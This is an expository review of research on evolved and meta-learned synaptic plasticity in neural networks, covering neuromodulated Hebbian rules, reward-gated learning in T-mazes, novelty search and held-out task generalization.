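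Their five-layer network learned to classify images from 250 labeled examples, presented one at a time. Error signals reached the earlier layers through fixed random connections, since brains are not known to have the precisely matched backward connections that backpropagation needs. With the usual rule for random connections, the network reached about 25% accuracy, compared with about 70% for backpropagation. The researchers then included ten candidate terms in the rule for the outer optimizer to tune and penalized large coefficients, which pushed the coefficients of the less useful terms toward zero.

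Three terms survived, and the tuned rule came close to backpropagation in accuracy. One term multiplies the receiving neuron's error by the sending neuron's activity, much like the delta rule. Another multiplies the two neurons' errors together. The third is Oja's rule, which uses no error signal but makes the features in the early layers less redundant. This experiment is closer to Chalmers's than to the maze task, because the outer optimizer passes on no weights and a teacher supplies the correct answers.

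The feedback connections can also be trained. *Learning to Learn with Feedback and Local Plasticity* (2020) describes networks that learned well through trained feedback connections, even though the feedback did not closely match the true gradient. According to Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum, trained starting weights contributed to the results here too.

### Sparse feedback and relational learning

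Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025) point out in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* that most current AI models keep their parameters fixed once in use, whereas animals keep changing their synapses. Some work on trained plasticity aims to narrow this difference. In *Enabling Continual Learning with Differentiable Hebbian Plasticity*, Thangarasa, Miconi and Taylor (2020) added a plastic part to a classifier's output layer to help it learn a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones.

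In many real situations, feedback is rare and delayed, so it is hard to know which synapses contributed to a success. Maoutsa (2025), in *Meta-learning three-factor plasticity rules for structured credit assignment with sparse feedback*, uses an outer optimizer to find local rules for recurrent networks under these conditions. Each weight change depends on the activities of the two connected neurons and one further signal.

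Other recent work trains plastic networks to learn relations between items. Miconi and Kay, in *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly in plastic neural networks*, gave recurrent networks a new set of random items with a hidden ranking in each lifetime. The first 20 trials included only pairs with neighboring ranks, such as B and C in a ranking of eight items from A to H. In each trial, the network chose one item and then received feedback on whether it was the higher-ranked one. The last ten trials could contain any pair. Gradient descent trained the starting weights, the plasticity and a signal that the network used to scale its own weight changes.

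After 30,000 lifetimes, the networks could usually choose correctly between two items they had never seen together. Like monkeys, they did better on pairs far apart in the ranking than on neighboring ones, although the first 20 trials contained only neighboring pairs.

Miconi and Kay then tested an ability that training had not targeted. A network learned items A to D and E to H as two separate lists, and then saw D and E together in four trials. Afterward it could also rank items from different lists, such as C and F. In a control test, the network saw E and F again instead of D and E. It did far worse than chance on pairs such as C and E, because E was first in its own list and C was near the bottom of the other.

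Two of the 30 training runs produced networks that learned by a simpler method. They changed only the ranks of the two items on display, which was enough for passable results on single lists but not for linking two lists. The more successful networks, which could link lists, also reactivated a recoded form of the neighboring items C and F when shown D and E, so the ranks of C and F changed too. The same architecture, tasks and outer objective therefore led to two different ways of learning.

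Levine and colleagues trained simpler networks without recurrent connections on a similar task. They froze the plastic weights before the test, so the networks could not learn from the test pairs. Their two designs, which differ in whether they generate one or two signals to control plasticity, chose correctly on 90% and 99% of the pairs that required inference. A plastic network with the four-term ABCD formula and no such signal reached 88%, which is not clearly different from 90% given the measurement error. MAML reached 70%. After trials that linked two lists, the two designs scored 92% and 98% without training on linking, and the ABCD network scored 84%.

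Networks trained only on lists of eight items could also rank lists of 20. Levine and colleagues take such untrained abilities as evidence that training had given the fixed weights a structure suited to ranking in general. They also analyzed the smallest network that could do the basic ranking task. Its plastic weights store a numerical estimate of each item's rank, and the network compares two items by subtracting one estimate from the other. To link lists, a network needed a second set of plastic weights to record which items had appeared together.

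These tests introduced new items, new list lengths and the need to link lists, but the relation to be learned and the meaning of the feedback stayed the same. Results were weaker when Levine and colleagues trained networks to learn both rankings and groupings in one lifetime, without indicating which task was current. The two-signal design scored about 88% on rankings and 77% on groupings, while the one-signal design scored 55% to 57% on groupings, where guessing gives 50%.

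## Letting reward control plasticity

Najarro and Risi's robot applied its evolved rules in the same way whether it was walking or stuck. Neuromodulation allows plasticity to depend on a measure of success, which dopamine may provide in animals. In 1993, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine activity in monkeys and found that it followed the difference between the reward the animals expected and the reward they got.

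### Neurons that gate plasticity

Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, let evolution build this kind of control into small networks with two types of neuron. Standard neurons drive other neurons in the usual way. Modulatory neurons have no effect on the activity of their targets and control only how much the targets' incoming connections change. Each neuron therefore adds up its inputs twice, once over the standard neurons to get its ordinary activation, and once over the modulatory neurons to get a second number, m. The weight change is:

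Δw = tanh(m/2) · η(A·pre·post + B·pre + C·post + D)

The part after the dot is the ABCD rule, with one set of five evolved coefficients for the whole network. The part before it is the gate, which lies between −1 and 1. If the rule alone would raise a weight by 0.5, the weight rises by 0.38 when m = 2, stays the same when m = 0, and falls by 0.38 when m = −2.

Reward reaches the network as an ordinary input, not as a term in this formula, and evolution may or may not connect that input to a modulatory neuron. Mutations could insert, duplicate or delete a neuron, and an inserted neuron was equally likely to be standard or modulatory. Evolution also set the innate weights, so these agents did not have to build their behavior from random initial weights.

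### A maze whose reward changes sides

The agents faced a T-shaped maze like the one Risi and Stanley later used, with a reward of 1.0 in one arm and 0.2 in the other. After collecting a reward, an agent also had to make the correct turn on its way back home to the foot of the T. A lifetime consisted of 100 trials, and the large reward changed arms after about 50 of them, give or take 15. Agents lost 0.4 points for a crash and 0.3 for failing to return home. Fitness was the total reward minus these penalties.

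Three of the network's inputs signaled a junction, the end of an arm and the home position. A fourth gave the size of the reward at the end of an arm and stayed at zero everywhere else. One output steered the agent, which turned left if the output was below −1/3, right if it was above 1/3, and otherwise went straight.

Soltoggio and colleagues also built a double maze with two junctions on each route and four ends, only one of which held the large reward. Agents had 200 trials in this maze and had to remember two turns on the way out and two on the way back.

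Even a perfect agent loses some reward while it searches. In the single maze, its first guess is wrong half the time, so it loses an average of 0.4 points there. It loses another 0.8 when it visits the old arm after the reward has moved. This leaves 98.8 points out of 100, the maximum that Soltoggio and colleagues give. The maximum for the double maze is 195.2, which is equivalent to getting the small reward on about six of the 200 trials in a lifetime.

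They compared three conditions, with 50 evolutionary runs each. In the first, they held the modulatory signal at zero, so the weights never changed. In the second, they held it at 1, so every connection changed all the time at 46% of the full rate. In the third, the modulatory neurons controlled the signal. They then tested the best network from each run in 100 lifetimes.

Both kinds of plastic network did far better than the fixed-weight networks. Modulation helped only a little in the single maze but considerably in the double maze, where the modulated networks came close to the maximum. In one 80-trial test, the experimenters moved the large reward every 20 trials. The agent tried different ends of the maze until it found the large reward, kept returning to that end until the reward moved, then searched again.

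The fixed-weight networks probably did poorly more because good solutions were hard to find than because such networks can't solve the task. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook that Sebastian Risi helped to write, describes an evolved recurrent network that kept the location of the large reward in its activity from one trial to the next. Soltoggio and colleagues likewise conclude only that fixed-weight solutions were harder to evolve. In preliminary runs with other population sizes and mutation rates, the modulated networks still outperformed the others, but by varying amounts.

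### What the modulatory neurons contributed

A network can contain modulatory neurons simply because mutations keep adding them. To test whether selection was preserving them, the experimenters continued evolution in the double maze for another 1,000 generations, with mutations that could delete neurons but not add them. The modulatory neurons disappeared completely when their signal had no effect on plasticity, but an average of two per network survived when the signal did affect it.

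The experimenters also switched off modulation in successful networks. The agents still moved along corridors and turned at junctions, and they crashed no more often than before. But none could learn where the large reward was, and most turned in only one direction, so they could not get home. With modulation off, the agents generally did worse than networks that evolved with unmodulated plasticity.

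The textbook chapter interprets this result as a sign that modulation helps separate the circuit that controls movement from the one that adapts it. The loss of homing complicates that reading, because the way home depends only on the turns the agent has just made, not on the size of the reward. If an agent without modulation can no longer make both turns, its modulatory neurons also took part in ordinary steering. Soltoggio and colleagues conclude that evolution had found a different way of organizing the whole network, rather than adding a layer of learning to a plastic network that already worked.

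One evolved network that solved the double maze had two modulatory neurons, one standard neuron and an output neuron. Its rule had A = B = D = 0, C = −0.38 and η = −94.6, which simplifies to:

Δw = 36 · tanh(m/2) · post

The sending neuron's activity plays no part in this rule, so it is not Hebbian. All of a neuron's incoming weights from standard neurons and inputs change by the same amount, including those from silent inputs. The changes can be very large. With m = 0.1 and an output of 0.5, each weight rises by about 0.9 in a single step. The evolved rule acted as a fast switch whose timing depended on the modulatory neurons.

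It is unclear how these networks connected a reward to the turn that led to it, and Soltoggio and colleagues did not analyze this. Each corridor was three steps long, so the agent had already left the junction when the reward input became active. The rule uses only present activity, so the network had to carry information about the turn across the gap in some other way.

### A learning rate that the network computes

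In *Backpropamine*, Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020) trained neuromodulated plasticity by gradient descent, and they knew of no earlier work that had done so. They started from differentiable plasticity, in which the effective weight is w + α · Hebb, and gave the network an extra output, M(t), to control its own weight changes. They tried versions with and without a memory of recent activity in the plasticity rule.

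In the simple form, M(t) replaces the fixed learning rate η:

Hebb ← clip(Hebb + M(t) · pre · post)

The clip function keeps the trace between −1 and 1. In the reward tasks, M(t) also lies between −1 and 1, so the network can speed up the changes, stop them or reverse them at any step.

The retroactive form divides the process into two parts:

Hebb ← clip(Hebb + M(t) · E)

E ← (1 − η) · E + η · pre · post

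Here E is an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent joint activity at the connection. It does not affect the network's output until M(t) turns it into a change in Hebb. Miconi and colleagues based this on experiments in which dopamine acted on synapses that had been active up to about one second earlier.

### One correct and one wrong answer

Suppose an agent sees a cue, responds to it and then learns whether its answer was correct. One connection has w = 0.1, α = 0.5 and η = 0.5, and both its traces start at zero. M is zero until the feedback arrives. The values of M in this example are invented, but a trained network could produce them:

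```

correct      wrong
step 1: cue, pre · post = 0.8
        E afterward                      0.40        0.40
step 2: response, pre · post = 0
        E afterward                      0.20        0.20
step 3: feedback arrives, M              0.90       -0.60
        change in Hebb = M · E          +0.18       -0.12
        new effective weight             0.19        0.04
```

The two trials are identical until the third step. The correct answer raises the effective weight from 0.10 to 0.19, and the wrong answer lowers it to 0.04. When the cue returns, the connection will have a stronger effect after the correct answer than after the wrong one.

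In the simple form, neither trial would change the weight. M is zero at the first step and the joint activity is zero at the third, so their product is zero throughout. A network that uses the simple form has to bridge the delay some other way, for example by using its recurrent connections to keep the relevant neurons active until the feedback arrives.

The average value of M matters too. Suppose a connection has an eligibility trace of 0.2 in every trial, whether or not the answer is correct, so its activity contains no information about success. If half the answers are correct, and M is 1 after a correct answer and 0 after a wrong one, Hebb still rises by an average of 0.1 per trial. If M is instead 0.5 and −0.5, the changes cancel. More generally, the average change is:

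average of M · E = (average of M) × (average of E) + covariance of M and E

When a weight changes in proportion to the trace times the reward signal, its average change is the product of their means plus their covariance. Learning from reward relies on the covariance, which measures how far the trace and the signal rise and fall together. The product of the means pushes the weight in one direction regardless of success. If the signal is the difference between actual and expected reward, it averages about zero once the expectations are accurate, which removes this push. Miconi and colleagues list this interference between ordinary Hebbian change and reward-based change among the problems their method has yet to solve.

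### Remembering which cue matters

Their first task resembled the example. In each lifetime, the program generated four new cues, each a random string of 20 bits, and made one of them the target. In each trial, the network received two of the cues, one after the other, and then had to report whether either was the target. It gained 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 point for a wrong one. A lifetime of 200 time steps contained about 15 trials, with blank steps inserted at random so that the network could not rely on timing alone.

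The recurrent networks had 200 neurons and received their previous answer and its reward as inputs. The outer optimizer was advantage actor-critic, the reinforcement learning method that had trained the unmodulated maze agents. Miconi and colleagues ran each design ten times. Networks with either form of modulation learned the task, but those with unmodulated plasticity or no plasticity did not.

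In an easier version of the task, the same four cues of four bits each returned in every lifetime, so the network had to learn only which one was the target. Unmodulated plastic networks also learned this, although they took somewhat longer to train. Modulation therefore isn't necessary for learning from reward. It seems to help when a network must memorize unfamiliar, complex cues while learning how they relate to reward.

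Agents with either form of modulation also collected more reward than agents with unmodulated plasticity in a slightly shorter version of the earlier maze task. The experiment used networks of 100 neurons and nine runs of each design. The difference between simple modulation and no modulation was statistically significant for at least part of training. The unmodulated agents could already learn where the reward was, so the difference was one of degree.

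### What M(t) responds to

The network computes M(t) and learns how to use its reward input, but the experimenter defines and supplies that input. In the cue task, the program checked each answer and sent the network a reward of 1 or −1 at the next step. The outer optimizer used the same rewards to tune the weights, the plasticity coefficients and the connections that produce M(t). Since the reward input always agreed with the outer objective, the experiment cannot show which of them a network would follow if they differed.

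Miconi and colleagues plotted M(t) for several successful networks and found no common pattern in how it responded to rewards and penalties. In one network, it tended to be positive after a reward and negative after a penalty, as one might expect. In another, it tended to do the opposite. In two others, it became strongly positive after feedback and then strongly negative.

The sign can vary because M(t) affects the output only through α · Hebb, and α can be negative. In the example above, a connection with α = −0.5 and M = −0.9 would have the same new effective weight, 0.19, as one with α = 0.5 and M = 0.9. A positive M(t) therefore does not by itself mean "good". To determine what a network treats as success, one would also need to know the plasticity coefficients and how the resulting weight changes affect behavior.

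### Gating without reward

The third test involved no reward. Miconi and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection with about 929,000 words for training. Their measure was perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 100 means that the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely words. The designs in each size class had about the same number of trained parameters:

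| Network | Trained parameters | Perplexity on test text |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.8 million | 104.26 ± 0.22 |
| With unmodulated plasticity | 4.8 million | 103.80 ± 0.25 |
| With simple modulation | 4.8 million | 102.65 ± 0.30 |
| With retroactive modulation | 4.8 million | 102.48 ± 0.28 |
| Larger LSTM | 24.2 million | 62.48 (62.40 to 62.60) |
| Larger LSTM with simple modulation | 24.2 million | 61.44 (61.37 to 61.68) |

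The figures for the smaller networks are means over 16 runs with 95% confidence intervals. Those for the larger networks are medians over five runs, with the lowest and highest values in parentheses. In both sizes, the best modulated network reduced perplexity by about 1.7%, a reliable but small improvement. In the smaller networks, most of the improvement came from the gating signal, while the eligibility trace added only 0.17 points, which was not statistically significant. The larger comparison had no network with unmodulated plasticity, so it can't separate the effect of gating from that of plasticity itself.

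Here the network computed M(t) from its own activity, and gradient descent tuned it to reduce prediction errors. A gating signal can therefore be useful simply by controlling when a network stores information. Soltoggio and colleagues point out in a later review that new learning can overwrite old skills when plasticity is always active. Miconi and colleagues cite evolutionary experiments that reduced this problem by limiting plasticity to the connections needed for the current task.

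More recent work returns to learning from feedback. AutoHebb, Miconi and Kay's ranking networks, and Maoutsa's rules for sparse feedback all depend on feedback whose meaning comes from the task, even when the network computes the gating signal itself.

### How a fixed habit can win

A network with a reward input and plastic connections won't necessarily learn from reward. Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009) explain in *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn* that evolution can often raise fitness more easily at first by finding a good fixed behavior than by evolving the ability to learn. Once a population has settled on a fixed behavior, the first steps toward learning may bring no benefit.

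The rewards and penalties that Soltoggio and colleagues used show how much a fixed habit can earn. Suppose an agent always goes to the same arm of the single maze and returns home. If the large reward is equally likely to start in either arm, the agent receives it in half of its trials on average:

100 × (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 60

In a single lifetime, the score depends on when the large reward moves. If it starts in the maze arm that the agent always chooses and moves after 35 trials, the score is 35 + 65 × 0.2 = 48. If it moves after 65 trials, the score is 72. In the double maze, the agent finds the large reward in a quarter of its 200 trials, so its average score is 200 × (0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 80.

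An agent that literally turns the same way at every junction does worse, because the way home from the left arm of the single maze requires a right turn. Such an agent pays at least 0.3 points per trial. The main stages compare as follows:

| Behavior | Single maze | Double maze |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes before reaching a reward in every trial | −40 | −80 |
| Always goes to the same end but never returns home | 30 at most | 20 at most |
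| Always goes to the same end and returns home | 60 | 80 |
| Learns where the large reward is, as well as possible | 98.8 | 195.2 |

An agent can gain 100 points in the single maze by learning to steer, without using the reward input at all. To gain the remaining 38.8 points, it must both vary its choice after a small reward and repeat it after a large one. An agent that varies its choice at random still averages 60, as does one that always repeats its first choice. A mutation that adds only one of these abilities therefore doesn't raise the average score, and lowers it if the mutation also disturbs steering.

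In *Novelty of Behaviour as a Basis for the Neuro-evolution of Operant Reward Learning*, Soltoggio and Jones (2009) describe similar building blocks. They consider varied behavior the evolutionary precursor of exploration, and conservative behavior the precursor of exploiting what an agent has found. Natural selection faces the same difficulty if neither precursor is useful without the other, although each may have benefits in a real environment that it doesn't have in a simple maze.

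How strongly a task favors fixed habits depends on its rewards. In the cue task, if the two cues in a trial are always different, the target appears in half of the pairs. An agent that always gives the same answer then averages zero points, so it has no positive score to lose. In a T-maze, raising the small reward favors fixed habits more strongly. With a small reward of 0.8, a fixed habit would earn an average of 90 points in the single maze, and perfect learning would add less than 10 more.

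### Selecting for new behavior

One way to avoid the problem is to stop selecting for the score. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that a measure of progress toward a goal can steer a search away from the steps that lead to it. They call this deception. Their alternative, novelty search, favors individuals whose behavior differs from what the search has already found, regardless of how well they perform.

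An invented example with eight trials shows how this can help. The large reward is in the left arm for the first four trials and in the right arm for the last four. L and R stand for the agent's choices:

| Agent | Choices | Large rewards | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | L L L L L L L L | 4 | 4.8 |
| Alternates | L R L R L R L R | 4 | 4.8 |
| Leaves after a large reward, stays after a small one | L R R R R L L L | 2 | 3.2 |
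| Stays after a large reward, leaves after a small one | L L L L L R R R | 7 | 7.2 |

The third agent uses the reward, but in the wrong direction. It earns less than the agent with the fixed habit, so selection by total reward would tend to eliminate it. Yet it may be much closer to the successful learner, because its behavior already depends on the reward input. In a network with modulatory neurons, reversing the sign of one connection might turn it into that learner. Novelty search may keep the third agent because its sequence of choices is unlike those of the first two.

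Risi and colleagues tested the idea in a T-maze whose deceptiveness they could adjust, and novelty search significantly outperformed selection by fitness. In *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search*, Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010) extended the analysis to several tasks with changing rewards. Novelty search discovered behaviors that could serve as stepping stones to learning and that fitness-based search missed.

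*Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors* describes a broader test in three versions of a T-maze that required agents to communicate, remember or learn. Selection by fitness often led to simple behaviors that did none of these, while novelty search often produced the required abilities. The paper's explanation is that such abilities depend on several parts of a network, which bring no immediate benefit while evolution is still assembling them.

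The method works only if the description of behavior distinguishes learners from non-learners. If an experimenter recorded just the first trial in the example above, all four agents would look identical, so the record has to cover trials before and after the reward moves. The experimenter therefore still guides the search by choosing what counts as different behavior, and must also pick out the good learners from the varied agents it produces.

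Reward-seeking behavior can appear in a population without direct selection for the amount of reward collected, although the two usually occur together. Under ordinary selection, agents that use the reward input to collect more reward leave more copies, but under novelty search they leave more copies only if they behave in new ways.

Ordinary selection can also succeed, as it did for Soltoggio and colleagues. They lined up the population, divided the line into groups of five and replaced four members of each group with copies of the best one. A successful genome could therefore spread only gradually, which gave other designs more time to develop and may have helped to prevent a fixed habit from taking over. They did not test how much this contributed.

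### Choosing among inherited behaviors

An agent that finds a reward after it has moved may still learn very little. Coleman, Blair and Clune (2014), in *Automated Generation of Environments to Test the General Learning Capabilities of AI Agents*, note that evolved agents frequently have one fixed behavior for each possible situation and try them in turn until one works. Such an agent needs to remember only whether to go left or right in a single T-maze, or which of four routes to repeat in a double T-maze, and the four routes may all be innate.

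The T-maze results are strong evidence that these agents change their choices in response to reward, since a habit alone could not produce their scores. The evidence is weak, however, that the agents can acquire a behavior evolution never prepared, and the mazes do not show this. One of the most demanding tasks that Coleman and colleagues found in earlier work required agents to learn to associate four inputs with four outputs, which gives 16 combinations to explore.

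They proposed testing agents in randomly generated environments instead. A program assigns random results to the actions available in each state and random rewards to the transitions between states. It can also vary the number of actions, the length of each trial and the number of environments. In their standard setup, an agent has eight trials in each of eight environments, and only the reward in the last trial counts. Like Chalmers's scoring, this avoids penalizing early exploration. However, the eight environments stay the same throughout an evolutionary run, so evolution can encode a suitable behavior for each, and eight trials are enough for an agent to try them all.

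## Inherited weights combined with lifetime plasticity

An agent that can only choose among inherited behaviors should fail when none of them fits its task. In a 2023 experiment that allows a test of this, Miconi evolved both the innate weights and the plasticity coefficients of small recurrent networks, then gave the networks a kind of task that had never counted toward fitness. He also repeated the experiment with some components removed, which gives evidence about how much of the networks' performance came from inheritance and how much from learning.

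### A held-out task of a different kind

In each trial, the network received two stimuli in succession, each 0 or 1, and then had to answer 0 or 1. A task fixes the correct answer for each of the four possible pairs, so there are 16 tasks. Miconi used 14 of them for evolution and withheld delayed match-to-sample, in which the correct answer is 1 if the stimuli are the same, and its negation, in which it is 1 if they differ.

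A network can do any of those 14 tasks by comparing a weighted sum of the stimuli with a threshold. To answer 1 only when both stimuli are 1, for example, it can use weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. This method fails for match-to-sample. With weights a and b, the matching pairs produce sums of 0 and a + b, while the other pairs produce a and b. The two groups have the same average, so no threshold can separate them. Chalmers's held-out tasks were easier in this respect because they were all linearly separable, like the tasks he used for selection.

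A network that can only use one of the 14 familiar mappings can still get some trials right on a withheld task. If the four pairs are equally common, it gets at most 75% right, because any two tasks differ on at least one pair.

Miconi shows that match-to-sample is also equivalent to a simplified version of a 1949 study by the psychologist Harry Harlow, in which monkeys had to find out which of two objects hid food. The first stimulus represents the object that the experimenter lifts, the second represents whether there is food under it, and the answer represents the object to choose next. If there is no food under object 1, the right choice is object 0.

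### Three nested loops

The experiment consists of three loops, and each one stores a different kind of information:

| Loop | Length | What changes | What it has to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 50 time steps | Activity of the neurons | The two stimuli |
| Lifetime | 400 trials of one task | Plastic part of each connection | The correct answer for each pair of stimuli |
| Evolution | 1,000 generations of 500 individuals | Innate weights and plasticity coefficients | How to learn tasks of this kind |

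Each network had about 70 neurons, so evolution tuned roughly 5,000 innate weights and as many plasticity coefficients. The network received only the stimuli and, after each answer, a signal for right or wrong, with no input identifying the task.

Miconi counts a loop as learning only if each pass acquires some unpredictable information and uses it before the pass ends. Dividing a trial into more time steps would therefore not add another level of learning. Animals have a further loop, in which experience with earlier tasks helps with later ones. Miconi left this loop out for simplicity, so his networks started afresh with every task.

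### Random nudges and later reward

The plasticity rule, called node perturbation, finds useful changes by trial and error. From time to time, the program adds a small random nudge to a neuron's activation. Each incoming connection keeps an eligibility trace, H, of the nudge multiplied by the input at that moment. When the reward signal R arrives after the answer, the rule changes the plastic part P of the connection:

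P ← P + η · R · H

An ordinary Hebbian rule would use the receiving neuron's full activity in place of the nudge. In an early version of the experiment, each neuron had a 10% chance of a nudge at every step, and R was the network's error with a minus sign, so it was never positive. Suppose a connection's input is 0.8 and its neuron gets a nudge of 0.3 up or down. The upward nudge leads to an error of 0.1 and the downward nudge to an error of 0.5. Leaving out the fading of the trace, the result is:

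```
                               nudge up    nudge down
H = nudge × input               +0.24        -0.24
R = -error                      -0.10        -0.50
R × H                           -0.024       +0.120
```

If both nudges are equally likely, R × H averages +0.048, so the connection grows stronger and pushes the neuron in the direction that reduced the error. With η = 0.03, the value used in the early version, P rises by about 0.0014 per trial on average, so learning takes many trials. If the error were 0.3 in both cases, the two changes would cancel.

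This keeps ordinary Hebbian changes from interfering with learning from reward, a problem that Miconi and colleagues left unsolved in their earlier work on neuromodulation. Because the nudges average zero, the traces do too, and only changes related to success build up over time. However, the rule cannot learn a simple association between two signals when the reward stays constant.

Miconi chose this rule by hand, and it is largely equivalent to REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Evolution determined only the network the rule operated in and how much each connection could change.

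### What evolution added

Before evolution, the networks had random innate weights and the same plasticity coefficient at every connection. They performed close to chance and barely improved over a lifetime, although they had the same plasticity rule and reward signal as the evolved networks. After evolution, networks could learn the match-to-sample task within one lifetime from stimuli and rewards alone.

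Miconi shows the accuracies for match-to-sample only as curves. In the early version, the tasks used during evolution excluded NAND, in which the answer is 0 only if both stimuli are 1, and its negation, AND. Networks were then tested on NAND. Over 300 generations, their accuracy in the last 100 trials of a lifetime rose from near chance to about 90% (median of six runs). A network that could only choose among mappings used during evolution would have reached at most 75%, so these networks had learned a new one.

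In the final version, he also tried withholding three other tasks: NAND, repeating the first stimulus, and answering 1 only to a 1 followed by a 0. Networks learned all three much more easily than match-to-sample, and sometimes did better on them than on the tasks used during evolution. Performance on a held-out task therefore depends on how hard the task is as well as how unfamiliar.

The new behavior required only small changes to the inherited network. In a typical run of the early version, the plasticity coefficients ended between 0.25 and 0.70, and no plastic part exceeded 0.14 in size after a lifetime on the withheld task. Learning therefore changed each effective weight by less than 0.1, while the innate weights ranged from −0.58 to 0.80.

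### Running the experiment without some of its parts

Miconi's control experiments narrow down what the networks needed:

| Version | Tasks used for training | Withheld task |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Learned | Match-to-sample: acquired |
| No evolution, one lifetime of 1,000 successive tasks | Poor | Match-to-sample: chance |
| No plasticity | Failed | NAND: failed |
| No plasticity, 150 neurons | Failed | NAND: failed |
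| Plasticity only among 10 neurons | Learned, with more noise | Acquired, less efficiently |
| Plasticity only between the two response neurons | Not reported | Chance |

The withheld task for the networks without plasticity was easier than match-to-sample, which makes their failure more informative. They also failed on the training tasks, so poor generalization does not explain their failure.

These networks were recurrent and received a signal for right or wrong, and the fixed-weight networks of Wang and colleagues needed only that to learn a gambling problem. Here, though, neural activity had to hold both the current stimuli and everything the network had learned about the task in earlier trials, which Miconi argues is too much for such simple networks. A limitation of the search may also have contributed to the failure, so a better optimizer might still find a solution with fixed weights.

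Leung and colleagues suspected that extra storage explained their plastic robot's advantage over an LSTM. But a version with plasticity among only 10 neurons still acquired the withheld task. It had 175 changeable numbers, counting both activities and plastic connections, which is close to the 150 activities of the larger network without plasticity. Storage capacity alone therefore does not explain the benefit. The kind of storage seems to matter more. Plastic connections change only after feedback, so new stimuli do not overwrite what they store.

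All the other connections in that version had fixed weights, and none of the 10 plastic neurons received stimuli directly. The inherited wiring must therefore have delivered signals that the plastic neurons could turn into correct answers.

### When evolution finds little use for plasticity

Miconi's networks could not do well without learning, because the training set included the negation of each task. Any fixed set of answers to the four pairs therefore scores exactly 50% on average across the 14 tasks. When a problem has a good fixed solution, evolution may fail to use plasticity that would help.

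*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* describes networks that grow from a genome of 54 numbers. Simulated chemicals spread across a grid and determine where cells divide, become neurons and form connections. The same genome always grows the same weights, so the network inherits them indirectly. The researchers then let every weight change by one rule:

Δw = η · pre · post − λ · w

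Unlike Miconi's rule, this one uses no reward and acts directly on the inherited weights. With λ = 0.01, a connection between silent neurons loses about 63% of its inherited weight in 100 steps.

The researchers first grew 50,000 networks from random genomes and tested them on balancing a pole on a cart. Plasticity improved networks that already worked fairly well but did little for bad ones. About 95% of the networks lasted fewer than 200 of the 500 steps, and even the best plasticity setting for each of them added only 2.2 steps on average. Networks that already lasted between 350 and 450 steps gained about 61.

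Competent networks did better when η was negative, which weakened connections between jointly active neurons. A negative η was best for 93% of the networks whose weights changed least and 64% of those whose weights changed most. On the task of swinging up a two-jointed arm, the best values were 10 to 100 times smaller and had no consistent sign. Of the competent networks, 151 did best with a negative η and 185 with a positive one. No single setting improved the average network on this task.

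When the researchers added η and λ to the genome, the evolved values also differed between the two tasks. The median η was −0.117 for the pole and −0.0045 for the arm. η was negative in 21 of 30 runs for the pole and 18 of 30 for the arm. The difference between these counts is too small to show that the tasks favor different signs, so the evidence that they do comes mainly from the larger survey.

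Evolving plasticity did not lead to higher fitness than evolution without it in any of the tests. On the pole task, every version reached a perfect score within two generations. A harder test doubled the mass of the arm's lower part at step 50 of each episode. Networks with evolved plasticity reached a median fitness of 0.775, compared with 0.786 without plasticity, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also needed a median of 10 generations to reach a fitness of 0.75, while networks without plasticity needed three.

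The survey had shown that 87% to 96% of competent networks could benefit from plasticity under this change if each had its own setting. Evolution instead found structures that coped with both masses. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* relates this to work by Lange and Sprekeler on "learning not to learn", in which a fixed strategy can win when finding a better one would take too much of an agent's lifetime. The authors also note that 200 generations may have been too few for evolution to exploit plasticity.

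A separate pole test shows that the benefit can come from adapting to a change. At step 200, the researchers doubled gravity or made the pole ten times heavier, and only then switched plasticity on. Networks with individually chosen settings kept 66% to 69% of the benefit they gained with plasticity on from the start.

### Adding plasticity after evolution

Plasticity can also be added after evolution has set the weights. In *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?*, Hammami, Barbulescu and colleagues (2025) evolved fixed weights for a small simulated robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot had to turn right at the junction if a light was present and left if it was absent. They then let Hebbian changes adjust the weights during each run and restored the evolved weights afterwards.

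The robot's current fitness F controls how fast the weights change. The base rate N is multiplied by F or by 0.2, whichever is larger:

effective rate = N · max(0.2, F)

F includes the robot's distance from the goal, so the outer objective becomes part of the learning process and adds information that the robot's light and distance sensors do not provide. However, the formula cannot reverse the direction of a weight change, as the signed signals in the work on neuromodulation could. If F is 0.1, the robot still strengthens the connections that produced its poor behavior, at a fifth of the base rate.

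When the experimenters dimmed the background light to a tenth of its original level, the evolved robot missed its goals by about 0.39 and 0.54 meters. With Hebbian changes, it came within about 0.03 meters of both. But under the original bright light, Hebbian changes at the same base rate, 0.002, ruined the robot's inherited skill, and the robot turned left immediately and got stuck near a wall.

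In a second experiment, Hammami and colleagues narrowed the corridors with two or four obstacles and used a base rate about 130 times lower. The robot with fixed weights failed in all four runs with obstacles, while the one with Hebbian plasticity reached the goal in all four and in both runs without obstacles. Each combination of turn and maze was run only once, and the experimenters had to find a suitable rate for each kind of change. They acknowledge that the robot would need some way to detect a change and set the rate itself.

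The failure in bright light resembles the earlier result in which prediction training harmed simulated animals from a population that had evolved without learning. Selection had favored weights that worked unchanged, regardless of whether they would still work after Hebbian changes.

### Selecting weights for what they can become

Evolution can also select starting weights based solely on how well a network performs after training. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) trained every network briefly by gradient descent in each generation and then scored it. The best networks passed on the weights they had before training, with random noise added, so their offspring did not inherit what they had learned.

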